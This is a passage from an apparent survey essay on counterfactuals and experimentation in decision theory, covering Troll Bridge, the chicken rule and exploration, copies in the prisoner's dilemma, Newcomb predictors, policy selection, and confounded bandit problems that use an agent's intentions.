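2. According to its code, the agent must have found a proof that crossing pays +10 or a proof that crossing pays 0.
3. Crossing cannot pay both −10 and one of these amounts, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA then also proves "if the agent crosses, its payoff is +10", because the first part is false. The agent crosses whenever such a proof exists. PA can verify this, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
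5. PA has now proved a contradiction, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.
6. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can prove this by going through steps 1 to 5, and by Löb's theorem it follows that PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof of P and a proof that staying pays 0. If PA is consistent, there is no proof that crossing pays more, so the agent stays.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, since the agent reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He does not object to its decision to stay. A consistent system like PA cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs cannot establish that the bridge is safe.

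Eisenstat gives a similar example in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* and calls the reasoning "causally backwards". It starts from the agent's crossing and infers something about the proof search that caused it. In a causal graph, do(cross) would cut the arrow from the search to the action and block this inference, but Eisenstat says we do not yet have a good equivalent for logic. His example also counts against the idea that the shortest proof identifies the right counterfactual. If the agent's proof search has a length limit, the proof that crossing ends badly is short. Any proof that crossing ends well must exceed the limit, because otherwise the agent would find it and cross.

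One reader objected that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no proof. Demski replied that the troll could count crossing by default as another dumb reason, though he had not checked this version in detail.

### Weighing the odds does not help

We might expect an agent that uses probabilities to take the risk. If it is 99.9% confident that the bridge will hold, crossing seems to be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. Demski therefore considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and follows the chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns probability zero to crossing. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

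Suppose there is a proof of P, the statement that crossing yields −10. The agent trusts proofs, so it expects −10 from crossing and prefers to stay. If it crosses anyway, the chicken rule must have made it do so, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if P is provable, P is true, and Löb's theorem again gives a proof of P. The agent now values crossing at exactly −10, however unlikely it thought an explosion was. Even if an explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, it would still give up the 10 points from crossing safely.

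Random exploration fails in the same way if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. If the agent had a proof that crossing yields −10 points, it could cross only by exploring or because of the chicken rule, and the troll punishes both. Demski says that an agent using logical induction might cross safely many times, gaining 10 points each time, then find the proof and never cross again. This is a serious problem for agents that reason about their own code, because the chicken rule and exploration were supposed to stop them from reaching false conclusions about actions they don't take.

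Demski considers Troll Bridge harder than the version in which the troll only punishes exploration. In that version, an ordinary reinforcement learner can keep crossing forever if it starts out optimistic enough, as the agent with the +9.8 average does. In Troll Bridge, optimism makes no difference once the agent finds the proof. We could make the simpler version equally hopeless by having the troll punish everyone who lacks a record of successful crossings. Nobody could then build up such a record, so every crossing would be punished and an agent that refused to cross would be reasoning correctly. In Troll Bridge, however, it seems that the agent could simply cross and be fine.

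### Is it sane to refuse?

Several readers of *Troll Bridge* defended the agent. One argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency. Since only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, this reader concluded, the agent should not cross. Another said that the agent's conclusion is right for an observer but not for the agent. On this view, someone who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but the agent should consider only what crossing would cause.

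Demski answers with an example from chess. Suppose a player can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only bad players endanger their queens and that a bad player would bungle the next moves, so she shouldn't try it. Demski eventually concedes that a foolish-looking move can be good evidence of more foolish moves to come. But her reasoning is circular if the move looks foolish only because she expects to play badly after making it.

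He also grants that refusing to cross may be sane for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it had an independent reason to avoid a bridge it could not prove safe. The agent that weighs probabilities lacks that reason, because it could have taken a calculated risk. This is a fair criticism of its choice, even though it correctly believes that, given how it decides, it would cross only if something had gone wrong.

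### Ways past the troll

Demski proposes separating an agent's counterfactuals from what it can prove. The agent would learn from experience what crossing leads to, and its expectation would have to match the results whenever it crossed. But a proof of "if I cross, I get −10" would not force it to expect −10. The argument then fails at the step where a proof of P makes the agent prefer to stay. Even with such a proof, the agent might cross because it expected to gain 10, which is not a dumb reason, so the bridge would hold. Löb's theorem then no longer yields a proof of P, and nothing lowers the conditional expectation to −10. The counterfactual and conditional expectations can therefore agree in practice, as Demski's Dutch book argument requires, although the agent does not calculate one from the other.

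One reader worried that the agent would ignore a conclusive proof. Demski accepts this as necessary for crossing, and adds that such an agent would never find the proof. The proposal also depends on where the agent gets its experience. If the troll punishes exploration, random crossings will teach the agent to expect −10, so it has to cross deliberately before it can learn that the bridge is safe. Demski has not built a complete theory of this kind.

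Another proposal limits how strongly a proof can move the agent's beliefs. *passing troll bridge* applies it to a logical inductor, whose probabilities are prices in a market of competing traders. The payoffs are 1 for an ordinary crossing, 0 for an exploratory one and 0.5 for staying. In the standard market, a trader that sees a proof of P can bet any amount on P without risk, so the price moves and the agent stops crossing. The modified market caps each trader's bets according to its wealth. The designer adds a rich trader, the enforcer, which buys shares in "crossing will pay" whenever their price falls below 51 cents. As long as the enforcer can keep the price above 50.5 cents, crossing looks better than staying, so the agent crosses.

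Traders who bet against the enforcer sell shares for at most 51 cents that pay $1 after every ordinary crossing. They profit only when the agent crosses to explore, which is rare, so they should run out of money before they can overwhelm a sufficiently rich enforcer. The post's author strongly expects this but does not prove it. The author calls the solution "horribly hacky" and suspects that the right one would not need exploration. The enforcer has much the same effect as making the agent optimistic at the start, except that a proof can no longer overrule the optimism. If ordinary crossings were also dangerous, the enforcer would keep losing its bets, and the agent would keep crossing until the enforcer ran out of money.

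A simpler suggestion is for the agent to stop thinking before it finds the proof. Demski replies that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still unreliable. It would also need a way to tell which thoughts to avoid, and if it wrongly avoided a useful one, it could not discover the mistake.

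## Is an action taken at random the same as one taken by policy?

The troll in the last section responded to whether an agent was experimenting. People and programs may instead respond to what an agent is disposed to do, which a single random act doesn't change. This is a problem for the consistency assumption, which says that an action has the same outcome regardless of how it was chosen.

### The honest guard who steals once

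Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it, and she is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code. Everybody in this world explores, so she cannot insist on a guard who never acts at random. She may not foresee a random theft, or may see no point in punishing an anomaly.

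Suppose the job pays $200 a shift and the goods are worth $500. The agent is honest, but on rare shifts it tosses a coin to decide whether to steal. On those shifts it makes $700 if it steals and $200 if it doesn't, so it learns that stealing adds $500. It then changes its policy and steals whenever it can. The interviewer reads the new code and doesn't hire the agent, which then earns nothing. Without a job, the agent has no more chances to steal, so its estimate stays at $500.

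The coin was a good instrument because it was unrelated to the employer's plans and affected the agent's income only through the theft. But "steal" covers two different treatments, as "lower your BMI" did. Stealing by chance while disposed to be honest yields $700 a shift, while being disposed to steal yields nothing. We could restore consistency by naming the two treatments separately, but positivity would then fail because the coin never assigns a disposition to steal.

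The example depends on the employer reacting to the reason for the theft. If she dismissed every thief, random thefts would also lead to dismissal, and the agent would correctly learn this from exploration.

Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, because people's expectations depend on the policy. A single burst of unexpected inflation may raise employment if firms mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own products. If a central bank creates such bursts regularly, firms come to expect them and the effect fades. Randomizing a few small departures from the usual policy does not solve this, because the public still expects the usual policy, so the experiment measures the effect of a surprise.

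A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. A new policy changes what the public later expects, and a candidate's policy on the day of the interview affects whether she gets the job. CDT can take both effects into account. The hard case is a guard who already has the job and is alone with the goods, because the interviewer has already read the code and the guard's choice can no longer affect the hiring decision.

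### Two copies of one program

The prisoner's dilemma shows how no interference can fail for similar reasons. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein consider the case in which both players are the same deterministic program, and use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
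| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates with some fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. CDT therefore recommends defecting. Since the programs are identical, they both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Exploration leads to the same result if each copy flips its own coin to decide when to explore. A copy that defects at random nearly always meets a cooperating twin and gets 3 instead of 2. Both copies learn that defecting adds a point and switch to it, and their average falls from about 2 to about 1. Further exploration then favors defecting, since a copy that cooperates at random gets 0 instead of 1.

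Now suppose the copies share a coin, so they always take the same action. They get 2 each when they cooperate and 1 each when they defect, so defecting appears to lose a point. If Y(x₁, x₂) is the first copy's payoff when the copies take actions x₁ and x₂, separate coins measure Y(defect, cooperate) − Y(cooperate, cooperate) = +1, whereas a shared coin measures Y(defect, defect) − Y(cooperate, cooperate) = −1. Statisticians who suspect interference also randomize whole groups, as Crépon and colleagues did with labour markets.

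Soares and Fallenstein say that a programmer who can alter one copy after the copying should make it defect, but a programmer writing the program that both copies will run should make it cooperate. They think an agent in the game should cooperate too, though they acknowledge that many decision theorists disagree.

Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate even with an imperfect copy, such as an opponent who is certain to match one's action 90% of the time. The expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 conditional on cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 conditional on defecting. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of a match exceeds 75%. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent "controls" an exact copy completely and a rough model of itself much less, but they don't know how to work this out.

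An agent may be able to notice that it has misjudged how a copy of itself will act. In *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), an agent plays chicken against its copy. In this game, two drivers head towards each other and each would prefer the other to swerve. The agent has several models of how its choice fits into the world, and one of them treats the copy's choice as fixed. That model makes driving straight on look good, so the agent sometimes crashes into its copy. The paper proposes comparing the payoff a model predicts for a choice with the payoff the agent expects given that it makes that choice, and rejecting models for which the two differ. The test gives little weight to choices the agent almost never makes, since its expectations about those are unreliable, so it can only catch errors about things the agent actually does. If a correct model is among the candidates and passes the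 test, the agent's average loss from not having known it at the start shrinks to zero.

### When thinking longer costs a million

Computing power can create the same gap between random and regular actions without a coin flip. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem that Gary Drescher raised and Vladimir Slepnev formalized, the agent in Newcomb's problem can run the predictor's whole calculation, while the predictor knows the agent only through general reasoning about its code. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a version with proofs. The predictor searches for short proofs about the agent in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to show that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves only truths. It fills the closed box only if it proves that the agent will one-box. The agent searches much longer, but in PA. It looks first for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000,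 then for one that pays $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action it finds.

1. The predictor's search is finite, so the agent can trace it and prove whether the box is full.
2. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and takes both boxes.
3. If the box is empty, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,000, finds nothing better, and takes both boxes.
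4. The predictor can prove all of this, so it leaves the box empty.

If we swap their abilities, the agent gets the million. The predictor now searches in PA for as long as it needs, and the agent searches for short proofs in ZFC. The agent cannot trace the predictor's search, but it can prove that the predictor will be right. It concludes that the box is full if and only if it one-boxes, so it takes one box.

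A commenter on the post partly defends the losing agent. PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no guarantee that the predictor reasons correctly, and perhaps it should take both boxes. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing pays nothing and fails to prove that it pays a million.

Exploration doesn't help the stronger agent. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, by Nisan Stiennon, gives a version for logical inductors, whose beliefs improve in stages. The agent decides with its beliefs at stage n, and the predictor has only the beliefs of stage n − 1:

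payoff = $1,000,000 × Pₙ₋₁(one-box) + $1,000 if the agent two-boxes

If stage n − 1 cannot foresee the agent's exploration, the agent learns to two-box and its payoff drops to $1,000. The same thing happened to the earlier agent when Newcomb's predictor could not foresee its coin flip.

### Exploring where others can see it

Demski responds in *Predictable Exploration* by proposing that the agent draw its random actions from a source that predictors can work out in advance. The agent would then learn what happens when it reliably takes an action. In Newcomb's problem, it would see that predictable two-boxing pays $1,000 and predictable one-boxing pays $1 million.

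This works badly in games. If an agent in the prisoner's dilemma predictably cooperates, its opponent can defect and collect 3 points. The agent would learn that cooperating earns nothing and settle on defecting. It would also learn little from acting predictably in games like rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to be unpredictable.

Demski therefore has the agent explore policies. One of these, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q and NicerBot with probability q + ε. With the payoffs above, the opponent's expected payoff is

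1 + 2(q + ε) − q = 1 + q + 2ε

which rises with q until q reaches 1 − ε. Against a player who always cooperates, the opponent's payoff is 3 − q, which falls as q rises. So an opponent who can see that it faces NicerBot does best by cooperating almost always, and the exploring agent discovers that being NicerBot pays well. No sequence of predictable single acts would have shown this, because the reward comes from the way NicerBot responds to its opponent.

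Demski notes that logical inductors that follow EDT or CDT would defect against NicerBot. A shrewd player might also train the agent to be generous by defecting unless the agent tries an even more generous policy.

### Letting an earlier stage decide

A more basic problem with predictable exploration is that if the agent can foresee its own experiments, conditioning on the other actions becomes unreliable again, because positivity requires the experiment to surprise the agent. Consistency, however, requires that the experiment not surprise anyone who responds to the agent's policy.

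Demski satisfies both by giving the experiment to an earlier stage of the agent, which knows less than the predictors do. He works out the details in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017):

1. Run the logical inductor to an early stage f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n. It could be log n, for example.
2. With that stage's beliefs, choose the policy p that has the highest expected utility conditional on choosing p. Occasionally choose a policy in a way that looks random to this early stage.
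3. Run the inductor to stage n and let p turn its beliefs into an action.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor runs for less time than the agent but long enough to reproduce the agent's first two steps. It therefore knows which policy the agent has selected, even when the selection was exploratory, and fills the box accordingly. The early stage has not yet worked out what the predictor does, so it can still treat whether the box is full as depending on its choice, and it selects one-boxing. If the predictor fills the box for anyone whose chance of one-boxing is at least 95%, the early stage can choose a policy that one-boxes just over 95% of the time, for an average of nearly $1,000,050.

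The same method takes the $10 bill in the five-and-ten problem and refuses to pay in XOR Blackmail. It fails on Troll Bridge because f(n), however slowly it grows, eventually reaches a stage that can find the proof that crossing goes badly.

Demski calls the method a "dirty trick", mainly because nothing in it determines f. An agent that chooses its policy too early still has chaotic beliefs, while one that chooses too late already knows what the predictor did and has no reason to one-box. One reader suggested having a still earlier stage decide which stage should choose the policy. Another replied that this only moves the trade-off, since an agent could find the right moment in general only if it already knew which facts to ignore.

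*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* ends with a view of counterfactuals in which a decision problem, seen from outside, is a function that can take different agents as input. An agent inside the problem can recover something like that function by going back to an early stage of its own reasoning, but each stage gives a slightly different function, and none of them is the correct one. If that is right, exploring at an early stage cannot measure a single fact about what would have happened.

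### Stiennon's attempt to keep the later knowledge

Facts that matter to the choice may still be unknown at an early stage. Stiennon extends the problem above with a fact X that looks like a fair coin toss until stage n. If X is true, two-boxing pays an extra $1 million. A good agent would two-box exactly when X is true, and the predictor, unable to tell whether it is, would put $500,000 in the closed box.

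Suppose the agent discovers that X is false. One-boxing is then worth $500,000. To value two-boxing, the agent uses an estimate from an early stage that explores predictably. That estimate assumes the box is empty and adds $1,000 to an even chance of the extra million, for a total of $501,000. Two-boxing therefore looks better, but an agent that predictably two-boxes when X is false gets only $1,000.

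Stiennon's repair combines the two stages. For an early stage k and a later stage n,

Pₙ(φ | A = a) = Σ_y Pₖ(φ | A = a, Y = y) · Pₙ(Y = y)

where φ is any result and Y is a variable that stage k considers independent of the action. The formula has the same form as the one that gave the effect of the drug by averaging over severity. The early stage supplies the result of each action for each value of Y, and the later stage supplies what it has since learned about Y. In the example, X can serve as Y, because the exploratory actions are unrelated to it. Two-boxing when X is false is then correctly worth $1,000.

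When X does correlate with the action, Stiennon builds Y from X and some extra randomness, so that Y carries as much information about X as possible while revealing nothing about the action. Stiennon measured that information *given the action*, and said in a later comment that this was a mistake. Y must carry as much information about X as possible without conditioning on the action. Otherwise the examples don't work, and neither does the theorem, which was meant to guarantee an agent at least as good as any that always takes the same action.

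An example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that X is true in 60% of the exploratory rounds with action 1 and in 30% of those with action 2. The construction can produce either of these versions of Y, where each row is one value of Y:

| X under action 1 | X under action 2 | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 30% | 0% |
| True | False | 30% | 60% |
| False | True | 0% | 30% |
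| False | False | 40% | 10% |

Both versions of Y are independent of the action, and each determines X when combined with the action, so they do equally well on Stiennon's original measure. But if the agent takes action 1 and finds that X is true, the first version implies that X would have been true under action 2 with a probability of one half, while the second implies that it would certainly have been false. As with the patient who recovered with the drug, the data don't determine which outcome under one action goes with which outcome under the other.

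The corrected measure favours the first version, in which Y alone reveals X 70% of the time instead of 10%. In effect, this assumes that the action changes X as rarely as the data permit. Stiennon also conceded that much depends on which facts the designer includes in X, and that including many is not enough.

### What is the experiment supposed to vary?

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) argues that the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about how to design an experiment. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacologist who varies a treatment, holds other causes fixed and records the effect. Decision theorists run the experiment in thought and calculate the averages from the description of the problem. They must still choose the independent variable, the thing the experiment varies.

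Greene's first experiment varies the act and holds fixed everything the act does not cause, including the prediction, so two-boxing adds $1,000. The second varies the decision theory a person uses. The prediction then changes as a result, and people whose theory recommends one-boxing end up far richer. Greene concludes that someone can care only about causes and still favour one-boxing. The answers stay the same if both boxes are transparent, though an agent following EDT then also takes both boxes and usually finds the large one empty. Sjölander's lottery over schooling puts Greene's second experiment into practice.

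Under the proposal, a correlation is not always a reason to act. In the smoking lesion problem, neither the act nor the decision theory affects who has the lesion, so varying either one shows that refusing to smoke only gives up a pleasure. In Ahmed's problem with Death, varying the theory supports paying for the coin that Death cannot predict, since the people who pay are much more likely to survive.

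Greene adds a condition that works like exclusion. The rewards must depend on what people choose or would choose, not on which theory they hold. If a demon kills everyone who believes CDT, their deaths don't count against the theory, just as poisoning every patient who took a flu drug wouldn't show that the drug is ineffective.

Greene also specifies that an experiment varying the act begins when the act becomes available, and one varying the theory begins when the person could adopt it. If a predictor made her prediction before the player was born, no theory the player adopts can affect it. Randomizing what kind of player gets born would change the prediction, but he says that this experiment tests an "agent generator" and provides no evidence about how rationally the resulting agents decide.

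### If I had chosen differently, would I have been a different program?

An agent that has read its own source code may find it hard to separate changing its action from changing itself. Suppose a robot learns that its program is A, goes left, and wonders what would have happened if it had gone right. Program A goes left in this situation as a matter of logic, so a world in which A goes right is contradictory.

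Jessica Taylor has proposed that the robot instead suppose that its source code depends on its policy. If it had gone right, it would have been running some other program, B, and would have read B when it looked at its code. This world contains no contradiction. The proposal also blocks the reasoning behind the five-and-ten problem, because a proof that program A takes the $5 no longer applies to the case where the robot takes the $10. However, the alternative world must differ from ours well before the choice, because the robot read its code before it chose, and its programmers wrote the code earlier still.

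One critic doubted that such worlds are good guides. Suppose going left has paid $10 many times. An agent that has seen this and still goes right must be odd, and the most plausible world containing it may also be odd, perhaps one where going right pays $100. The robot might then go right to resemble the agent in that world. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine a program that maximizes money and picks the smaller sum. She accepted that her view would have much in common with EDT, since both treat a choice as relevant to what sort of agent one is.

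Tossing a coin avoids this difficulty because one program can then produce either action. But the program and its policy are the same however the coin lands, so the toss cannot show what would follow from being program B.

### Acts, policies and whole agents

The experiments in this section seem to test the same question but lead to different answers. The guard's figures are per shift and exclude the rare exploratory shifts. Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time.

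| Effect of | Randomizing one act | Randomizing the policy before others respond to it |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing | +$500 | −$200 |
| Defecting against a copy | +1 point | −1 point |
| Two-boxing | +$1,000 | −$979,000 |

The timing matters as much as what the coin selects. If the coin changed a player's policy after the predictor had read it, the estimated effect of two-boxing would again be a gain of $1,000.

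Randomizing whole agents would measure the effect of the entire design, not just the policy. If a company built half its guards to one design and half to another, the designs might differ in speed, knowledge and reputation as well as honesty. An employer might refuse one design because she distrusts its manufacturer. We would correctly learn which design earns more, but we would need Greene's version of exclusion to credit the difference to the policy.

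An obvious objection to basing a choice on either of the broader experiments is that an agent standing in front of the boxes can vary only its act. The predictor has already read its policy, and somebody else chose its design. Even rules that look back to an earlier moment may not help. Edward McClennen proposed that people should carry out the best plan they previously resolved on, but Greene points out that a player who first hears about the game at the boxes has made no such resolution.

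Some one-boxers accept part of the objection. *Notes on can you control the past* says that the box is full because a certain algorithm one-boxes, and that a person is a larger thing wrapped around that algorithm. The person at the boxes isn't the instance that the predictor examined, so it is odd to say that she controlled the past. On this view, the algorithm she follows controlled it. A two-boxer can accept this and still ask why she should follow the algorithm now, when departing from it would gain her $1,000. The one-boxer answers that if she departs from it, departing is what her algorithm does, and an accurate predictor will have foreseen that too.

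The objection is much weaker for someone who writes an agent's program before any predictor reads it. She can vary the policy, and her choice causes the later predictions, so even under CDT she should use the right-hand column.

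## What is lost when randomization overrides the agent's own inclination?

An agent can learn from its own first inclination if that inclination responds to conditions the agent has not noticed. For example, a doctor may feel uneasy about giving a drug to a particular patient without knowing why. Assigning the treatment by coin flip keeps the unease from biasing the comparison, which is the point of randomizing, but the trial's average result does not show whether the unease was a good guide.

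### A casino that exploits its customers' habits

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an imaginary casino with two slot machines. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half the time, independently of who is playing. Sober gamblers go to machine 1 when the lights are off and to machine 2 when they blink, while drunk gamblers do the reverse. The gamblers are unaware of this habit, but the casino has studied it, and its machines detect drunkenness and adjust the chance of winning.

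| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common, so the success rates are:

- Following the inclination: (10% + 10% + 20% + 20%) / 4 = 15%
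- Playing a machine chosen at random: 30%, because each machine averages (10% + 50% + 40% + 20%) / 4
- Going against the inclination: (50% + 50% + 40% + 40%) / 4 = 45%

The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. Inspectors pay gamblers to play randomly assigned machines, find a rate of exactly 30%, and approve the casino, although its ordinary customers win half as often. The randomization is sound, and the experiment correctly measures how often people win when their machines are assigned at random.

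This trial doesn't help an agent choose a machine, because both pay out 30% of the time. Watching ordinary customers doesn't help either, because both machines pay them 15% of the time. With other payouts, the machine that does better in a trial can do worse among ordinary customers. In a second example, customers win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, but in a trial machine 2 does slightly better, at 37.5% against 35%. The best strategy is again to go against one's inclination, which wins 45% of the time.

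### A separate effect for each inclination

Let I be the action the agent is inclined to take. The relevant quantity is E[Y(a) | I = i], the average outcome of action a when the agent is inclined towards i. Among gamblers inclined to play machine 1, this average is 15% for machine 1 and 45% for machine 2. Statisticians use "the effect of the treatment on the treated" to mean the average difference in outcome between taking an action and not taking it, among those who would naturally take it. In the infection example, this effect was the 10 points by which the drug helped the people who chose it.

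A trial mixes the groups together:

E[Y(1)] = P(I = 1) · E[Y(1) | I = 1] + P(I = 2) · E[Y(1) | I = 2] = 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 45% = 30%

Bareinboim and colleagues therefore replace the usual rule, which picks the action with the highest E[Y | do(A = a)], with this one:

when inclined towards i, choose the action a with the highest E[Y(a) | I = i]

The regret decision criterion is so named because the agent considers before acting whether it would regret following its inclination. Like the smoker in the tickle defence, the agent treats an urge as evidence.

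Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call the same rule the counterfactual decision criterion. They prove that the best policy that uses the agent's inclination does at least as well as the best policy that ignores it, because an agent can always choose the same action whatever its inclination. If the inclination is unrelated to the potential outcomes, the two policies do equally well.

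An agent's inclination helps it choose only if the best action differs between people with different inclinations. Confounding alone does not guarantee this. In the infection example, sicker people were more inclined to take the drug, but the drug helped everyone equally, so an agent that recorded its inclination would make the same choice as one that didn't.

### Interrupting the agent before it acts

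With two actions, the missing quantity can be calculated from a trial and a record of ordinary behaviour. Solving the equation above for the gamblers inclined to play machine 2 gives (30% − 0.5 × 15%) / 0.5 = 45%. With three actions this fails, because the trial result for each action combines two groups whose outcomes nobody has observed separately.

A direct experiment might seem impossible too. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, note that evidence and action can contradict each other, so no experiment could reproduce both. Someone who has played machine 1 cannot also have played machine 2 instead. Bareinboim and colleagues avoid the contradiction by catching the choice while it is still an intention:

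1. Let the agent deliberate as usual, and interrupt it just before it acts.
2. Record the action it was about to take.
3. During the trial, choose the actual action at random, regardless of the intention.
4. Record the outcome, and keep a separate average for each pair of intended and actual actions.
5. After the trial, whenever the agent intends i, take the action with the highest average among the occasions when it intended i.

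With 1,000 gamblers, each of the four pairs of intended and actual machines would have about 250 plays. The averages would be close to 15% where the machines match and 45% where they differ. An ordinary trial makes the same random assignments but skips step 2, so it can't separate matching plays from differing ones.

### How much the intention is worth

The casino is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it has to learn. Bareinboim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each using Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with roughly the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. They measured regret, which here is how many fewer wins the agent gets than a player who knows who is drunk and whether the lights are blinking.

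| Average wins lost in 1,000 plays | Casino | Second set of payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Also uses the intention | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Also starts from records of ordinary play | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The ordinary method wins 30 of every 100 plays instead of 45. It never improves, because there is no better machine to find. Most of the improvement over this method comes from using the intention. The version in the last row also favours whichever option is ahead, so the records may not account for all of its remaining advantage.

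A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that if the intention can be measured, this is "just" a contextual bandit, a problem in which an agent sees some relevant information before each choice. Another reviewer observed that if the options were relabelled "follow the intuition" and "go against it", a standard method would quickly learn to choose the second. The authors largely agreed, but replied that nobody had previously distinguished intended from executed actions in bandit problems, and that the distinction shows how to use records of ordinary behaviour. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee add that an intention differs from ordinary context because intervening replaces it, whereas a patient's age, for example, stays the same whoever picks the treatment. This difference is a good reason to collect the data carefully, but once the agent has recorded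 its intention, it can use that record like any other context.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee also give a version that explores and exploits at the same time. It runs a separate copy of a standard algorithm, UCB, for each intention. UCB picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate, and is more optimistic about actions it has rarely tried. With K actions, the total regret after T rounds is at most a constant times K√(T log T), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. This bound is √K times as large as the bound for a single copy of UCB, because the agent has more averages to learn. With four actions the bound doubles, and the agent gets no benefit in return if its intentions turn out to be uninformative.

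They state that in some environments, any algorithm that ignores intentions loses at least 0.5 per round, and they give the casino as the example. But the loss in the casino is 0.15 per round. A loss of 0.5 would require a casino in which the machine a gambler prefers never pays and the other always does.

The intention can belong to someone other than the final decision-maker. In another example from Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, a computer manages a shop's stock and sees what the manager intends to order. Reversing her decision earns 0.9 per period on average, while following it earns 0.1. They describe a trade-off between autonomy and performance, because a computer that never consults the manager loses the information in her intentions. They offer a planning method for a computer that can consult her only a limited number of times.

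### Which counterfactuals can an experiment reach?

In *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2024) work out what else such experiments can measure. They call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions produces samples from it. The main obstacle is that each causal process can act on a given case only once. For example, once a patient has taken a drug, an antidote cannot make her a patient who never took it.

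To check whether a distribution is realizable, one lists every variable that helps produce the quantities in it and the conditions under which each variable must arise, leaving out values that the experimenter sets directly. If experimenters can make every intervention the causal graph allows, the distribution is realizable exactly when no variable is listed under two different sets of conditions.

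- P(I, Y(2)), the joint distribution of a gambler's intention and the result of playing machine 2, is realizable. Each gambler has one intention and makes one play.
- P(Y(1), Y(2)), the joint distribution of the results on both machines for the same play, is not. The outcome would have to arise twice, once from each machine.

The regret decision criterion needs only realizable counterfactuals. Whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it is an unrealizable counterfactual, because it involves her outcomes both with and without the drug. Recording her intention therefore doesn't settle whether she would have recovered anyway.

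Some realizable distributions are more surprising. Suppose auditors suspect that software for issuing speeding tickets is biased against red cars. People who buy red cars may drive faster, so comparing red cars with blue ones isn't enough. But the auditors can edit the footage of a blue car to make it red, and the software then reacts to a red car driven exactly as the blue one was. This combines the effect of blue on the driving with the effect of red on the ticketing, which is possible because driving and ticketing are separate processes and each happens once. The method works only if the software gets the colour solely from the footage.

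Raghavan and Bareinboim also simulate a court where a judge assigns drug offenders to counselling or peer support. The judge's choices work for 75% of high-risk offenders but only 25% of low-risk ones. In a randomized trial, the better treatment works for 60% of each group.

| Strategy | No new offence within three months |
|---|---|
| Let the judge decide | 35% |
| Give everyone the trial's better treatment | 60% |
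| Use the judge for high-risk cases and the trial for low-risk ones | 63% |
| Follow the judge in high-risk cases and do the opposite in low-risk ones | 75% |

The judge has noticed something relevant about the low-risk offenders but responds to it wrongly. A policy-maker can discover this only by recording, before randomizing the treatment, what the judge would have done.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) extends the approach to agents that can choose which of several connected variables to change. It requires the available experiments to be stated explicitly, because "a mathematically defined counterfactual need not be experimentally available".

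### When nobody can overrule the choice

Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, object to the casino method because doctors can rarely interrupt a patient who is about to take a pill and make her do something else. Overruling a patient or a doctor is often impossible or unethical, so the data the method needs may not exist. Stirn and Jebara (2018), in *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits*, give the example of a doctor who overrides an algorithm's choice because the patient is having an allergic reaction.

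In these settings an algorithm can only recommend a treatment. Its recommendation acts as an instrument for the treatment the patient takes, and under the usual assumptions the data can identify effects on compliers. The algorithm receives data on the patient's choice only after making the recommendation, and that choice often doesn't show whether the patient is a complier.

Kallus (2017), in *Instrument-Armed Bandits*, shows that "the best treatment" then becomes ambiguous. In his example, five-eighths of patients follow any recommendation. The rest take treatment 1 if the algorithm recommends 1 or 2, and treatment 2 if it recommends 3. The average payoffs are:

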